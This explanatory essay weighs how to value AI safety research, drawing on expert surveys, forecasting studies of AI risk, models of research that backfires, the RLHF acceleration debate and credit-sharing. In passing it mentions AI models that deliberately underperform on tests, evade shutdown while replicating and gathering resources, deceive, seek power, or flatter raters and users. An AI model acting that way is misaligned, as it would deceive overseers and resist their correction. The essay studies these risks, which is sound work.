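In a 2025 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to rate research areas on importance and tractability, which is easier than stating how many times better one area is than another. Experts can give such ratings quickly, and they rarely contradict themselves because they never compare two areas directly. But the ratings contain much less information about the size of the differences between areas.

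Of the 76 areas that received enough ratings to rank, research on how new abilities emerge as models grow came top, with a score of 21.25. Research on the mathematics of how training searches for good solutions came last, with 4.67. The top score is only 4.6 times the bottom one, but this is weak evidence of how much the areas differ in value, because scores can only range from 1 to 25. In the March 2022 experiment, the average person's best document was worth about 40 million times as much as the worst. If the same people had rated those documents from 1 to 5 on two questions, the ratio could not have exceeded 25.

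The survey defines severe harm as anything above 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, so a rater could give a 5 both to work that prevents an accident with 200 deaths and to work that prevents extinction. Converting the ratings into basis points, lives or dollars requires a separate estimate of how much harm research in each area would prevent.

Comparisons between areas are less reliable than they look because different people rated different areas. Experts chose the fields they knew, so an area may score well because its raters are generous. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether people favored their own work. In a pairwise comparison, the same person judges both items, so a general tendency to be generous cancels out.

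The small number of ratings adds to the problem. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, its score would have dropped to 19.1 and it would have tied for fourth place. The survey left another 29 areas out of the ranking because they had two or fewer ratings on at least one question, so their absence reflects who responded rather than how valuable the areas are. These included every area under privacy, fairness, accountability and ethics, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research.

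The results are more reliable where more people answered. Sixteen experts rated research on detecting hidden abilities in AI models, including models that deliberately do badly on tests. Their ratings averaged 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, with little disagreement. The twelve who rated AI designs that allow mathematical proofs of safety disagreed far more. Their tractability ratings had a variance of 2.97, and even a group split equally between 1s and 5s would have a variance of only about 4.4. Their average therefore describes almost nobody's view. A fund might learn more by asking the two sides what evidence would change their minds than by surveying more people.

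Ratings can also help a fund match projects to its budget if it considers importance and tractability separately. Controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability with an extra $10 million. A small fund might reasonably look elsewhere, but a government with $500 million should not rule the area out on this evidence. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* lists the ten most important priorities separately from the ten most cost-effective. Many of the most important are also among the hardest to carry out and tend to need governments or other large institutions.

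## How far a finding would move estimates of risk

One can ask experts how much a piece of research's result would change their minds, instead of asking what the research is worth. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did this in two studies published in 2024. Participants estimated the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and then how that estimate would change if some earlier event happened, such as a war or a discovery about AI. FRI used the answers to score how informative each event would be. The score puts very different findings on one scale, but it measures how much people expect to learn from a finding, which can differ greatly from how much good the finding would do.

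### A debate between worried and unworried forecasters

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The 11 "skeptics" were two domain experts and nine superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy recommended a $150,000 grant for the project.

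The two groups disagreed about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition of catastrophe was narrower than Zhang's. It covered only extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship would not count.

For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for shorter-term questions, most of which would have answers by 2030. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. They estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely a catastrophe would be after a "yes",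 and the researchers calculated the corresponding estimate for a "no".

The debate changed few minds. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

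### How the score works

Suppose a person puts the risk at p today and would put it at q after hearing an answer. FRI measures the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Each answer then counts in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. If c is the probability of "yes", and q₁ and q₀ are the estimates after "yes" and "no", the value of information is

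VOI = c × D(q₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(q₀, p)

Despite its name, this is not EVSI, which measures how much better a decision turns out. FRI divides it by the most that this person could learn from any question, which is what they would learn from a crystal ball that showed whether the catastrophe will happen:

maximum = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

The resulting percentage is the share of their uncertainty about the catastrophe that the person expects the answer to remove.

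Someone who puts the risk at 10% might consider an experiment with a 20% chance of a result that would raise their estimate to 26%. Otherwise, the estimate would fall to 6%. The two divergences are 0.104 and 0.010, and their weighted average is 0.029. The maximum is 0.325, so the experiment scores 8.9%. Raising the estimate to 26% would leave this person less certain than before, since 26% is closer to 50% than 10% is. But on average over both results, they expect to become more certain.

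Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. As a share of the maximum, the first change counts about six times as much as the second, but in basis points the second is 30 times as large. A fund that wants to remove as many basis points of risk as possible could therefore rank the same findings very differently.

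### What outside evaluators might find

The table gives median scores for some of the most informative questions that events will settle by 2030.

| Event | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Major powers are officially at war for a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
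| Outside evaluators find that leading AI models can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

Each group's top question was whether people the group already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because such people would change their minds only after learning something surprising. The question is therefore a poor guide for a funder, who can't tell from it which research would produce the surprise.

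The question about outside evaluators is more useful because it describes a research result. The question is whether METR or a similar group will conclude, by the end of 2030, that the best models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether AI models could be catastrophically dangerous.

A concerned participant with the alias Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and the chance of this finding at 31.5%. The finding would raise Yael's estimate of the risk to 30.5%, and its absence would lower it to 19.4%. These answers give a score of 1.35%, the same as the concerned group's median. The median skeptic gave the finding a 1% chance, but would raise their estimate of the risk to 1% if it occurred, ten times the skeptics' usual estimate.

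A high score doesn't show whether a finding would be good or bad news, because the score rises whether estimates of risk go up or down. Some concerned participants would be more worried by the finding because it would mean dangerous AI was closer than they had thought. Others would be less worried because the evaluators had caught the danger in time.

The researchers also calculated which questions would bring the groups closer together, and this one ranked first. Yael and Blake, a skeptic who put the risk at 0.2%, were 22.7 percentage points apart. The finding would widen that gap to about 30 points and its absence would narrow it to 19, for a weighted average of 21.5. Most of the agreement would come from the concerned group becoming less worried if the finding did not appear.

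Small changes in procedure greatly affected the scores. Participants answered almost the same question about evaluators twice, once in ten minutes and once in an hour. The skeptics' median score was 0.05% the first time and 0.90% the second.

### Interviews in search of better questions

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each to find informative questions. The catastrophe in this study was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Interviewees named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the risk. They usually described a chain of three events, such as one by 2030, one by 2050 and one by 2070.

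The team turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and then about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. Eleven concerned experts each answered a random selection from the shortlist. On average, the superforecasters put the risk at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%. The studies are not independent, since all eight superforecasters had taken part in the earlier debate.

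| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't make a repeat less likely | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel or housing | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
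| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

These scores are means, so one person can dominate them. A single superforecaster scored the question about bank accounts and voting at 25%. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven superforecasters' scores averaged about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the questions within either group, so the rankings are weak evidence about which research to fund.

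The evidence that the interviews helped is better. Among questions for 2030, the superforecasters found the new ones nine times as informative, on average, as popular questions about AI from public forecasting sites. The highest-scoring popular question, at 0.28%, was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI.

### What has changed since 2024

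Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a journal version of the debate study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis*. Other recent work concerns two weaknesses of the method, its cost and the quality of its forecasts.

McCaslin and colleagues thought their main limitation was the amount of labor involved, and suggested that language models could do some of it. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a system that does much of this work for research papers. It reads a paper, writes yes-or-no questions, reviews them and forecasts the answers. It selects questions mainly by importance, tractability, neglectedness and urgency, rather than by how far an answer would move an estimate of risk.

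Most of the forecasts behind FRI's scores date from 2023, and some are probably out of date. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up to FRI's earlier tournament found in September 2025 that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI benchmark results that then occurred. Errors like this affect estimates of risk as well as the score. Suppose a skeptic with the group's median answers raises the chance of the evaluators' finding from 1% to 50%. If the risk they would estimate after each possible answer stays the same, their overall estimate has to rise from 0.1% to about 0.55%.

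A single probability also may not describe what people know about AI risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. Someone could reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident they are of rolling a star, and 4/6 when asked how possible a star is. Discovering that the three unknown sides are blank would lower the second number to 1/6 and leave the first unchanged. A survey that recorded only the first number would give this discovery a score of zero.

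### Why the average shift is zero

A person's estimate today should already include everything they expect to learn. If someone expected tomorrow's evidence to bring their estimate down from 10% to 8% on average, they would have no reason to wait and should say 8% now. In symbols, with the same letters as before,

p = c × q₁ + (1 − c) × q₀

The experiment that might raise the estimated risk from 10% to 26% has a one-in-five chance of doing so and a four-in-five chance of lowering it to 6%. The expected estimate after the experiment is therefore 0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 6% = 10%, the same as before. Nobody can consistently expect an experiment to lower their own estimate on average.

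The rule also limits how much a skeptic can expect their estimate to rise. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%. That person also cannot give an event a 5% chance and say the risk would be 10% if it happened, because that event alone would contribute 0.5% to the total risk. Participants in the interview study often broke the rule at first, and the survey asked people to revise such answers.

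Group medians can also appear to break the rule. The concerned group started at 25%, and its median estimates were 25% if evaluators reported the dangerous abilities and 22.8% if they didn't. Unlike Yael's estimates, these medians need not average out to the starting figure, because each can come from a different person.

Research looks far too valuable if we forget that the possible later estimates of risk, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one. Among the concerned, the median chance of a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030 was 5%, and the median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 2% if one appeared. For a person with exactly these numbers, the absence of a solution would raise the estimate to 26.2%. Weighted by its 95% probability, that rise cancels the 115 basis points we get by multiplying the 23-point drop by 5%, so the search should not be credited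 with them.

Research that produces a solution can still lower the risk. The surveys don't measure by how much, because most participants seem to have treated each event as a sign of the state of the world rather than as a change made with everything else held fixed. For example, a new AI regulation might make a forecaster more worried, even if the regulation itself helps, because governments pass such rules when AI looks dangerous.

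A measure can also do a lot of good without being informative. The question of whether the United States would require tests of AI systems before their release scored zero for the median person in both groups, but this doesn't mean such tests are useless. In the example of the fund choosing between two agendas, agenda B would also score zero, because it was certain to cut risk by 1.5 bp and so nobody would learn anything from its success.

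### From a shift to a decision

Turning a score into a value requires knowing what someone would do differently after each answer. One skeptic in the debate thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. Suppose a study has a 3% chance of raising this person's estimate from 1% to 25%, and would otherwise lower it to about 0.26%. The study would score 39%, far more than any question in the tables. If the person would also recommend the same policies at 0.26%, the study has no value as a guide to their recommendations.

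The same study could be very valuable to a government that followed Jones's model. If a bad result raised the government's estimate of the risk from 1% to 10%, recommended spending under the model, with consistent units, would rise from nothing to 15.8% of GDP a year.

A tiny shift can also be valuable. Suppose existential risk is 10% before the fund backs either agenda, and backing A without a test lowers it to 9.98%. If the fund runs the 80% accurate test and follows the result, the risk falls to 9.9765% on average. The fund should lower its estimate by that extra 0.35 basis points as soon as it commits to the test. The result will then move the estimate to 9.968% or 9.985%, a shift of less than one basis point. The test scores only about 0.00001%, but it is worth about $9 million at NunoSempere's median price of $26.7 million per basis point, because a bad result makes the fund switch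 to B.

FRI's plans cover part of what is missing. McCaslin and colleagues describe a later stage in which experts and forecasters predict which policies would reduce risk the most and what they would cost. *About FRI* lists conditional forecasts of policies among the institute's current work. For the question about evaluators, Yael would have to estimate how much a delay in releasing new models would reduce the risk, with and without the finding. Someone would also have to estimate whether the finding would cause the delay.

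## Research that may do harm

Most of the estimates so far assume that research does some good. Hazem's calculator for careers in AI safety, for instance, has no input for harm. But several of the researchers who valued NunoSempere's nine grants gave negative values to some of them.

A fund can still put a value on a project that might backfire. Suppose the project has a probability q of doing good worth g, and otherwise does harm worth h. Its expected value is

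qg − (1 − q)h

which is positive when q is above h / (g + h). If the harm would be as large as the gain, the project needs better than even odds. If the harm would be four times as large, it needs odds better than 80%.

With q at 0.7 and both g and h at 1, the project is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A fund that could first learn whether the project would help or harm would go ahead 70% of the time and otherwise do nothing, which is worth 0.7. That knowledge is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, three-quarters as much as the project itself. A test that is right 80% of the time is worth only 0.1, and one that is right less than 70% of the time is worth nothing, because the fund would go ahead even after a bad result.

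Some people who work on AI put their own odds close to the break-even point. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote, in the discussion of MichaelStJules (2021), *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, that whenever he investigates an AI-related project, he concludes that it is nearly as likely to do harm as good. If "nearly as likely" means a q of 0.52, and gain and harm are equal, a project is worth 0.04 and learning its sign is worth 0.48, twelve times as much. Muehlhauser responded by working mostly on building knowledge and training people. That partly postpones the problem, since the people he helps to train will do work of uncertain sign themselves.

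An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable believes this work reduces existential risk, but sees about a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake. At those odds, the work has positive expected value only if the possible harm is less than three times the possible gain.

### A model with a setting for backfire

Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares ways of doing good, released a model in 2023 in which an AI safety project can raise the risk of extinction as well as lower it. The user enters a range for each input, and the software draws 150,000 sets of values from those ranges. In each draw, the project helps, backfires or has no effect, with probabilities the user can change. A backfire can cause an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

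Forum users have reported the default settings for two hypothetical projects on AI misalignment, a small one and a "megaproject" costing $8–20 billion. According to a 2026 comment, the small project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and the megaproject has a 97.3% chance. If either project does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good.

| | Small project | Megaproject |
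|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good effect | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Chance of a harmful effect | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Harm, as a share of the gain from success | 30% | 30% |
| Expected value, as a share of the gain from success | 2.2% | 1.6% |

The 30% is easy to misread. According to an explanation elsewhere, a backfire adds 30% of the risk that a successful project would have removed, but the 2026 comment describes it as a 30% rise in the probability of extinction. In the forum discussion of *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, a user quotes the small project's gain from success as 1 to 55 microdooms. At the top of that range, the project's expected value is about 1.2 microdooms. If a backfire instead raised a 10% risk of extinction by 30%, to 13%, it would add 30,000 microdooms, and the project would have an expected loss of about 320.

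On the intended reading, possible harm reduces the project's value by only 13%, and the project breaks even when an effect has a 23% chance of being good. If the harm were as large as the gain, it would reduce the value by 43%, and the break-even chance would be 50%.

A Rethink Priorities staff member told readers to put very little trust in these default numbers, because the team had failed to agree on what the values should be. A reader also found it odd that the megaproject is more likely than the small project to have no effect, since spending billions should make an effect of some kind more likely. The staff member who replied agreed.

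The megaproject's price of $133–333 million per basis point, corrected from the figure that NunoSempere cites, is probably still too low. It relies on a forum user's calculation that the project would cut risk by 0.6%, which someone else pointed out ignores backfires. The megaproject has only a 1.9% chance of doing good, so a success would have to remove 32 percentage points of risk for the average cut to be 0.6%. A user quoted the model's range for a successful project as 0.1 to 5 points, but didn't name the project. If that range belongs to the megaproject, the expected cut is at most 500 basis points × 1.6%, or about 8 basis points, and each basis point costs at least $1 billion.

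#### Why the average changes sign

When Rethink Priorities models a very long future, the average value of a project to reduce existential risk can be positive in one run of 150,000 draws and negative in the next. This is mostly sampling noise. At the top of the small project's range, the project prevents an average of only 0.2 extinctions per run, so in most runs it prevents none. Occasionally it prevents or causes one extinction in a future that might have held an enormous population, and that single draw determines whether the average is positive or negative. The average stabilizes after billions of draws.

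A commenter suggested a better method, in which the project's effect on the probability of extinction is calculated directly, only the value of survival is simulated, and the two are multiplied. This would remove most of the noise, but it would not test whether the 70% is right.

The multiplication also assumes that backfires are equally likely in small and large futures. Suppose a small future is worth 1 and a large one 1,000, both are equally likely, and a backfire does as much harm as a success does good. If the chance of backfire is 30% in each, the project's value is 0.4 × 500.5, or about 200. If it is 5% in small futures and 55% in large ones, the overall chance is still 30%, but the value is about −50. Rethink Priorities warns that such a correlation could make reducing existential risk look massively harmful, though it has no particular reason to expect one. If a backfire does only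 30% as much harm as a success does good, the chance of backfire in large futures would have to exceed 77% for the project's value to be negative.

Donors who dislike causing harm more than they like doing good may also reject these projects. According to one forum user, nearly all of the model's results for the megaproject are negative under the settings for risk-averse donors. A simple way to represent an aversion to causing harm is to multiply every harm by a fixed weight, and the default project becomes unattractive once that weight passes 7.8. But a fund that cares only about whether a catastrophe happens has no reason to use any weight other than 1, because adding a basis point of risk is exactly as bad for it as failing to remove one.

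### Whether RLHF sped up commercial AI

The best-known real case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way to train an AI system on people's judgments when nobody can write down exactly what the system should do. People compare two outputs and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each output a score r that predicts these choices, usually by the rule

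P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

The developer then trains the original system to produce outputs with high scores. The reward model turns many judgments about pairs into one value for each item, roughly as Moss did with the researchers' comparisons of documents.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that a simulated robot could learn to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to train language models to follow instructions. Its raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained with RLHF, came out that November and set off a surge of investment.

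Critics argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a safety technique, made AI much easier to sell and so brought dangerous systems closer. They also worry that RLHF teaches a model to look good to its raters, which could hide problems from the people who most need to see them.

Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems until a basic method worked, and that many proposals more ambitious than RLHF also train models on human judgments. He thought the commercial effect was small, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well at the time, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more useful. He added that holding RLHF back might have led people to underestimate what models could do, making progress later but more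 sudden. He did not claim that all work on RLHF is good, and he objected to treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment.

The claim about imitation is open to question. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, raters preferred models trained with RLHF to models of the same size trained only on demonstrations. But this doesn't show how much less popular ChatGPT would have been without RLHF. Christiano's claim that others would have developed the method is more plausible, because every company wants its product to do what customers ask. If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers deserve less blame for the acceleration, but also less credit for the benefits.

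The harm then depends on how much time the research took away. Hazem's assumption that each doubling of safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk gives a rough value for that time. If total research grows by 25% a year, one month adds 0.027 of a doubling and removes about 0.14% of the remaining risk. With the risk at 10%, that is 1.4 basis points. Work on RLHF that brought dangerous AI forward by one month would therefore have to remove 1.4 basis points in some other way to break even, or about 8 if it brought dangerous AI forward by six months. NunoSempere thinks the whole AI safety field has removed between 1 and 200 basis points. One month of acceleration would outweigh everything the field has achieved at the bottom of his range, but would hardly matter at the top. The calculation leaves out the extra money and attention that ChatGPT brought to safety research, which could offset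 some of the loss.

By 2025 RLHF was a standard part of training chatbots, and its weaknesses were well known. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and said that a new reward signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed. Opinion on the earlier research remains divided. In 2026 a commenter on Hazem's estimate wrote that much past safety research had probably done harm by making AI easier to commercialize, and that more theoretical work would have been better. The commenter advised people not to start a career in the field until they could explain how earlier work did harm and how theirs would avoid it.

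An estimate of the field's past effect may not apply to the next grant. NunoSempere notes that even if the field once did harm by drawing attention to AI, that attention now exists whatever safety researchers do. His price of $26.7 million per basis point of risk removed counts only the field's benefits. If there were a 30% chance that the field had instead added as much risk as he thinks it removed, the price would be about $67 million.

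#### Safety that makes a release possible

Whether a safety method does harm often depends on what companies would do without it. Suppose a company's new system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and researchers find a way to reduce this to 4%. If the company would have released the system anyway, the research removes 16 percentage points of risk. If the company would have withheld the system at 20% but releases it at 4%, the research adds 4 points.

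The break-even formula gives 4 / (16 + 4), so the research is worth doing if there is at least a 20% chance that the company would have gone ahead regardless. Harm becomes more likely if the method only appears to work. If the true risk stays at 20% but the company believes it is 4%, the research does not reduce the risk and may cause a release that would not otherwise have happened.

Companies have commercial reasons to stop their chatbots from insulting customers, so outside researchers who work on that may add little safety while freeing company staff to improve products. Companies have less reason to pay for theory that applies only to much more powerful systems, so such theory is more likely to add to the total amount of safety research. But it could do more harm if it turned out to be the last thing needed to make those systems profitable.

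### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025), take this worry much further. They ask us to imagine a climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which would help her grip the rock. With the chalk she would climb higher and fall farther, so a kind bystander should refuse.

The three philosophers argue that safety work may make an eventual AI failure worse. They assume that a serious failure, meaning an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, is certain, that failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and that safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. If people also shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, it follows that they shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument does not apply to sterilizing surgical instruments, because clean instruments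 don't become more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt the optimistic view that safety could improve faster than the danger grows, because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and because preventing all harm takes more precision than causing it. Even if AI helped with safety enough for protection to match the danger on average, the danger would sometimes exceed the protection, and the later this happened, the worse it would be.

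They have a similar worry about measures that only limit the damage. Suppose damage grows with the square of the time until failure, and such a measure makes the date of failure less predictable without changing the average date. A failure that always comes in year 5 does 25 units of damage, while one equally likely to come in year 2 or year 8 does 34 units on average.

The weakest part of the argument is its focus on the first failure. Suppose an early failure would do 1 unit of damage and a later one 1,000. If the early failure ended the danger for good, safety work that delayed it would be justified only if it prevented the later failure more than 99.9% of the time. But if companies carried on after the early failure, with a 90% chance of reaching the later one anyway, the expected damage without safety work would be 1 + 900 = 901 units. Safety work would then be justified if it prevented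 the later failure 10% of the time.

Cappelen and colleagues consider this objection through the example of a terrorist who will attack a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack bigger, but it is obviously right if the other attacks will happen regardless. They reply that an early AI disaster might make later ones less likely, just as an attack on the village might lead the town to protect itself. This is possible, but an early disaster helps only if people respond to it well, and elsewhere Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could learn from failures fast enough to keep up with AI.

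A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that Cappelen and colleagues had overlooked a halt to building more powerful systems, which some of the most worried people want. A halt would not make an eventual failure worse by letting systems become more powerful first. Another reader, who develops alignment methods, accepted that the argument applied to such methods, but observed that companies were rushing ahead even without promising ones. If so, alignment methods make little difference to how powerful systems will be when they fail.

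The argument also depends on failure being close to certain. In a reply to critics of a different paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend several challenges to the hope that alignment will succeed, including the claim that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. Those challenges could justify a high probability of failure, but the difference between that and certainty matters, because a 10% chance of preventing the later failure was enough in the example where companies carry on.

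### Alignment and the risk of vast suffering

Some people worry less about extinction than about futures with suffering on an enormous scale, which they call s-risks. An AI that killed everyone and filled the universe with paperclips might create no suffering. MichaelStJules argues that alignment research, by making such an outcome less likely, may make futures in which conscious beings exist and can suffer more likely. An AI that cares about roughly the right things could also be worse than one that doesn't care about people, because it would have a concept of suffering, and a mistake or a threat from a rival could lead it to try to cause suffering. *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* points to a similar argument by Brian Tomasik about slightly misaligned AI.

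The forum user steve2152, who works in the field and declares this as a conflict of interest, answered with a dartboard analogy. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want, some parts of the board around it are terrible futures, and missing the board produces neither happiness nor suffering. If researchers would otherwise miss the board, slightly better aim could be harmful. But steve2152 expects every developer to hit the board, because they all want their systems to do roughly what they ask and the obvious techniques will achieve that much. In that case, better aim moves darts towards the bullseye.

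The disagreement is partly about where the darts would land without the research. Suppose 10% would hit the bullseye, 30% the rest of the board, which is the dangerous area, and 60% the wall. If research changes this to 20%, 40% and 40%, the chance of landing in the dangerous area rises from 30% to 40%. But if 90% would have landed in the dangerous area and none on the wall, the same ten-point gain at the bullseye lowers that chance from 90% to 80%.

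MichaelStJules doubts that better aim would help even then, since an AI closer to human values may create many more conscious beings and conflict with others over them. But steve2152 doesn't equate safety research with giving an AI all human values. Researchers might conclude that doing so is too dangerous and recommend systems with narrower tasks.

Basis points of existential risk give the same weight to an empty universe and one full of suffering, so a fund would have to decide separately how much worse the second is. If a project removes 1 basis point of extinction risk but adds 0.01 basis points of s-risk, it breaks even for someone who considers the suffering 100 times as bad as extinction. Nobody has good evidence for the 0.01 figure, and the true value could be negative. MichaelStJules thinks the uncertainty is so deep that one may have no basis for choosing any number. steve2152 compares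 that attitude to that of a firefighter who won't spray a burning wall because anything might happen when it gets wet. A clear benefit should count for more than a vague possibility of harm, but MichaelStJules has described a fairly specific route to harm, which deserves its own estimate for research that teaches AI human values in detail.

### When a finding reaches other people

The formula for EVSI seems to rule out harm from research. For a single decision maker,

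E_x [ max_d E( V(d) | x ) ] ≥ max_d E( V(d) )

The right side is the value of the best choice without the result x. Someone who sees x can always make that same choice, so the best choice after seeing x must be at least as good by their own estimate. Averaging over every possible result preserves the inequality. A misleading result can still make the outcome worse in a particular case, but a rational person can't expect to do worse on average. The proof assumes the information is free and that having it doesn't change what anyone else does.

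An example from steve2152 applies to such research. Two equally skilled teams are about to play a new board game, and one studies the rules for an hour while the other watches television. The first team may come up with some bad ideas, but it is still more likely to win. MichaelStJules accepts that unpublished research is mostly harmless, apart from the time it takes, but is more concerned about publication.

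Suppose a laboratory discovers how to make a model pursue long tasks more reliably. It can use the discovery to build better safety tests, which removes 3 basis points of risk. If it publishes, a careless competitor will use the same discovery to build a more dangerous system, which adds 5. The discovery is therefore worth 3 basis points if kept private and −2 if published. The competitor may still be acting rationally by its own standards, because it gains profit while the added risk falls on everyone.

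The laboratory could keep the discovery secret, but it might leak. If the chance of a leak is ℓ, the research is worth 3 − 5ℓ basis points, so it is not worth starting if ℓ is above 60%. Several laboratories may also make the same discovery. If ten of them each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the laboratory most optimistic about publishing decides for everyone.

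Some research does harm through the attention it attracts rather than its technical details. NunoSempere suggests that people who warned about powerful AI may have persuaded less scrupulous people to build it. He notes that members of the rationality community, a movement with an early interest in AI risk, were involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies' success attracted imitators. Even if a fund favored work such as interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model and seems to him unlikely to do harm directly, that work could still draw attention to how powerful AI may become.

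MichaelStJules and steve2152 disagree mostly about how common harmful publications are. steve2152 thinks most technical safety research helps on some plausible views and does no harm on any. One example is an analysis of what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit in an AI's memory. He suggests examining other papers case by case and changing them to remove the risk while keeping the benefit. The laboratory in the example might publish its safety tests and leave out the training method. If the tests alone let other companies remove another 1 basis point of risk, and the competitor can't use anything in them, the discovery is worth 4 basis points instead of −2.

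## Dividing credit between results that depend on one another

Most of the estimates so far value one project at a time. A fund that has backed many projects may want to add these values, but the total can be wrong even if each value is correct.

Suppose one team builds a test that catches deceptive AI models and another finds a way to retrain them. Together, the test and the retraining cut existential risk by 6 basis points (bp). Neither reduces risk alone, because deceptive models have to be both identified and fixed. The counterfactual value of each result is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Removing either one would eliminate the whole reduction, so each has a counterfactual value of 6 bp. Both teams can honestly report 6 bp, but if the fund adds the two figures, it will claim a 12 bp reduction when risk fell by only 6 bp.

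Now suppose the two teams find different fixes, either of which alone would reduce the risk by the full 6 bp. Each fix then has a counterfactual value of zero, because the other would have achieved the same reduction without it. Adding these values gives the fund a total of zero, even though the risk fell by 6 bp.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised, gives each team 3 bp in both cases. It supposes that contributors join one at a time, and averages what each adds over every possible order. The test adds nothing if it comes first and 6 bp if it comes second, for an average of 3. With two interchangeable fixes, whichever comes first adds 6 bp and the other adds nothing, which also averages 3. If v(S) is what a group S achieves by itself, the Shapley value of contributor i among n contributors is

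φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every group S that does not contain i, and the first bracket is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Results can also overlap partly. If two results each halve a 10% risk, the first lowers it to 5% and the second to 2.5%. Together they remove 7.5 percentage points, though each would remove 5 alone. Their counterfactual values add up to only 5 points, because each removes 2.5 points once the other is in place. The Shapley value is 3.75 points each. This kind of overlap hardly matters for small projects. Two results that each remove a hundredth of a 10% risk are worth 10 bp each alone and 19.9 bp together.

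### Tests whose values do not add

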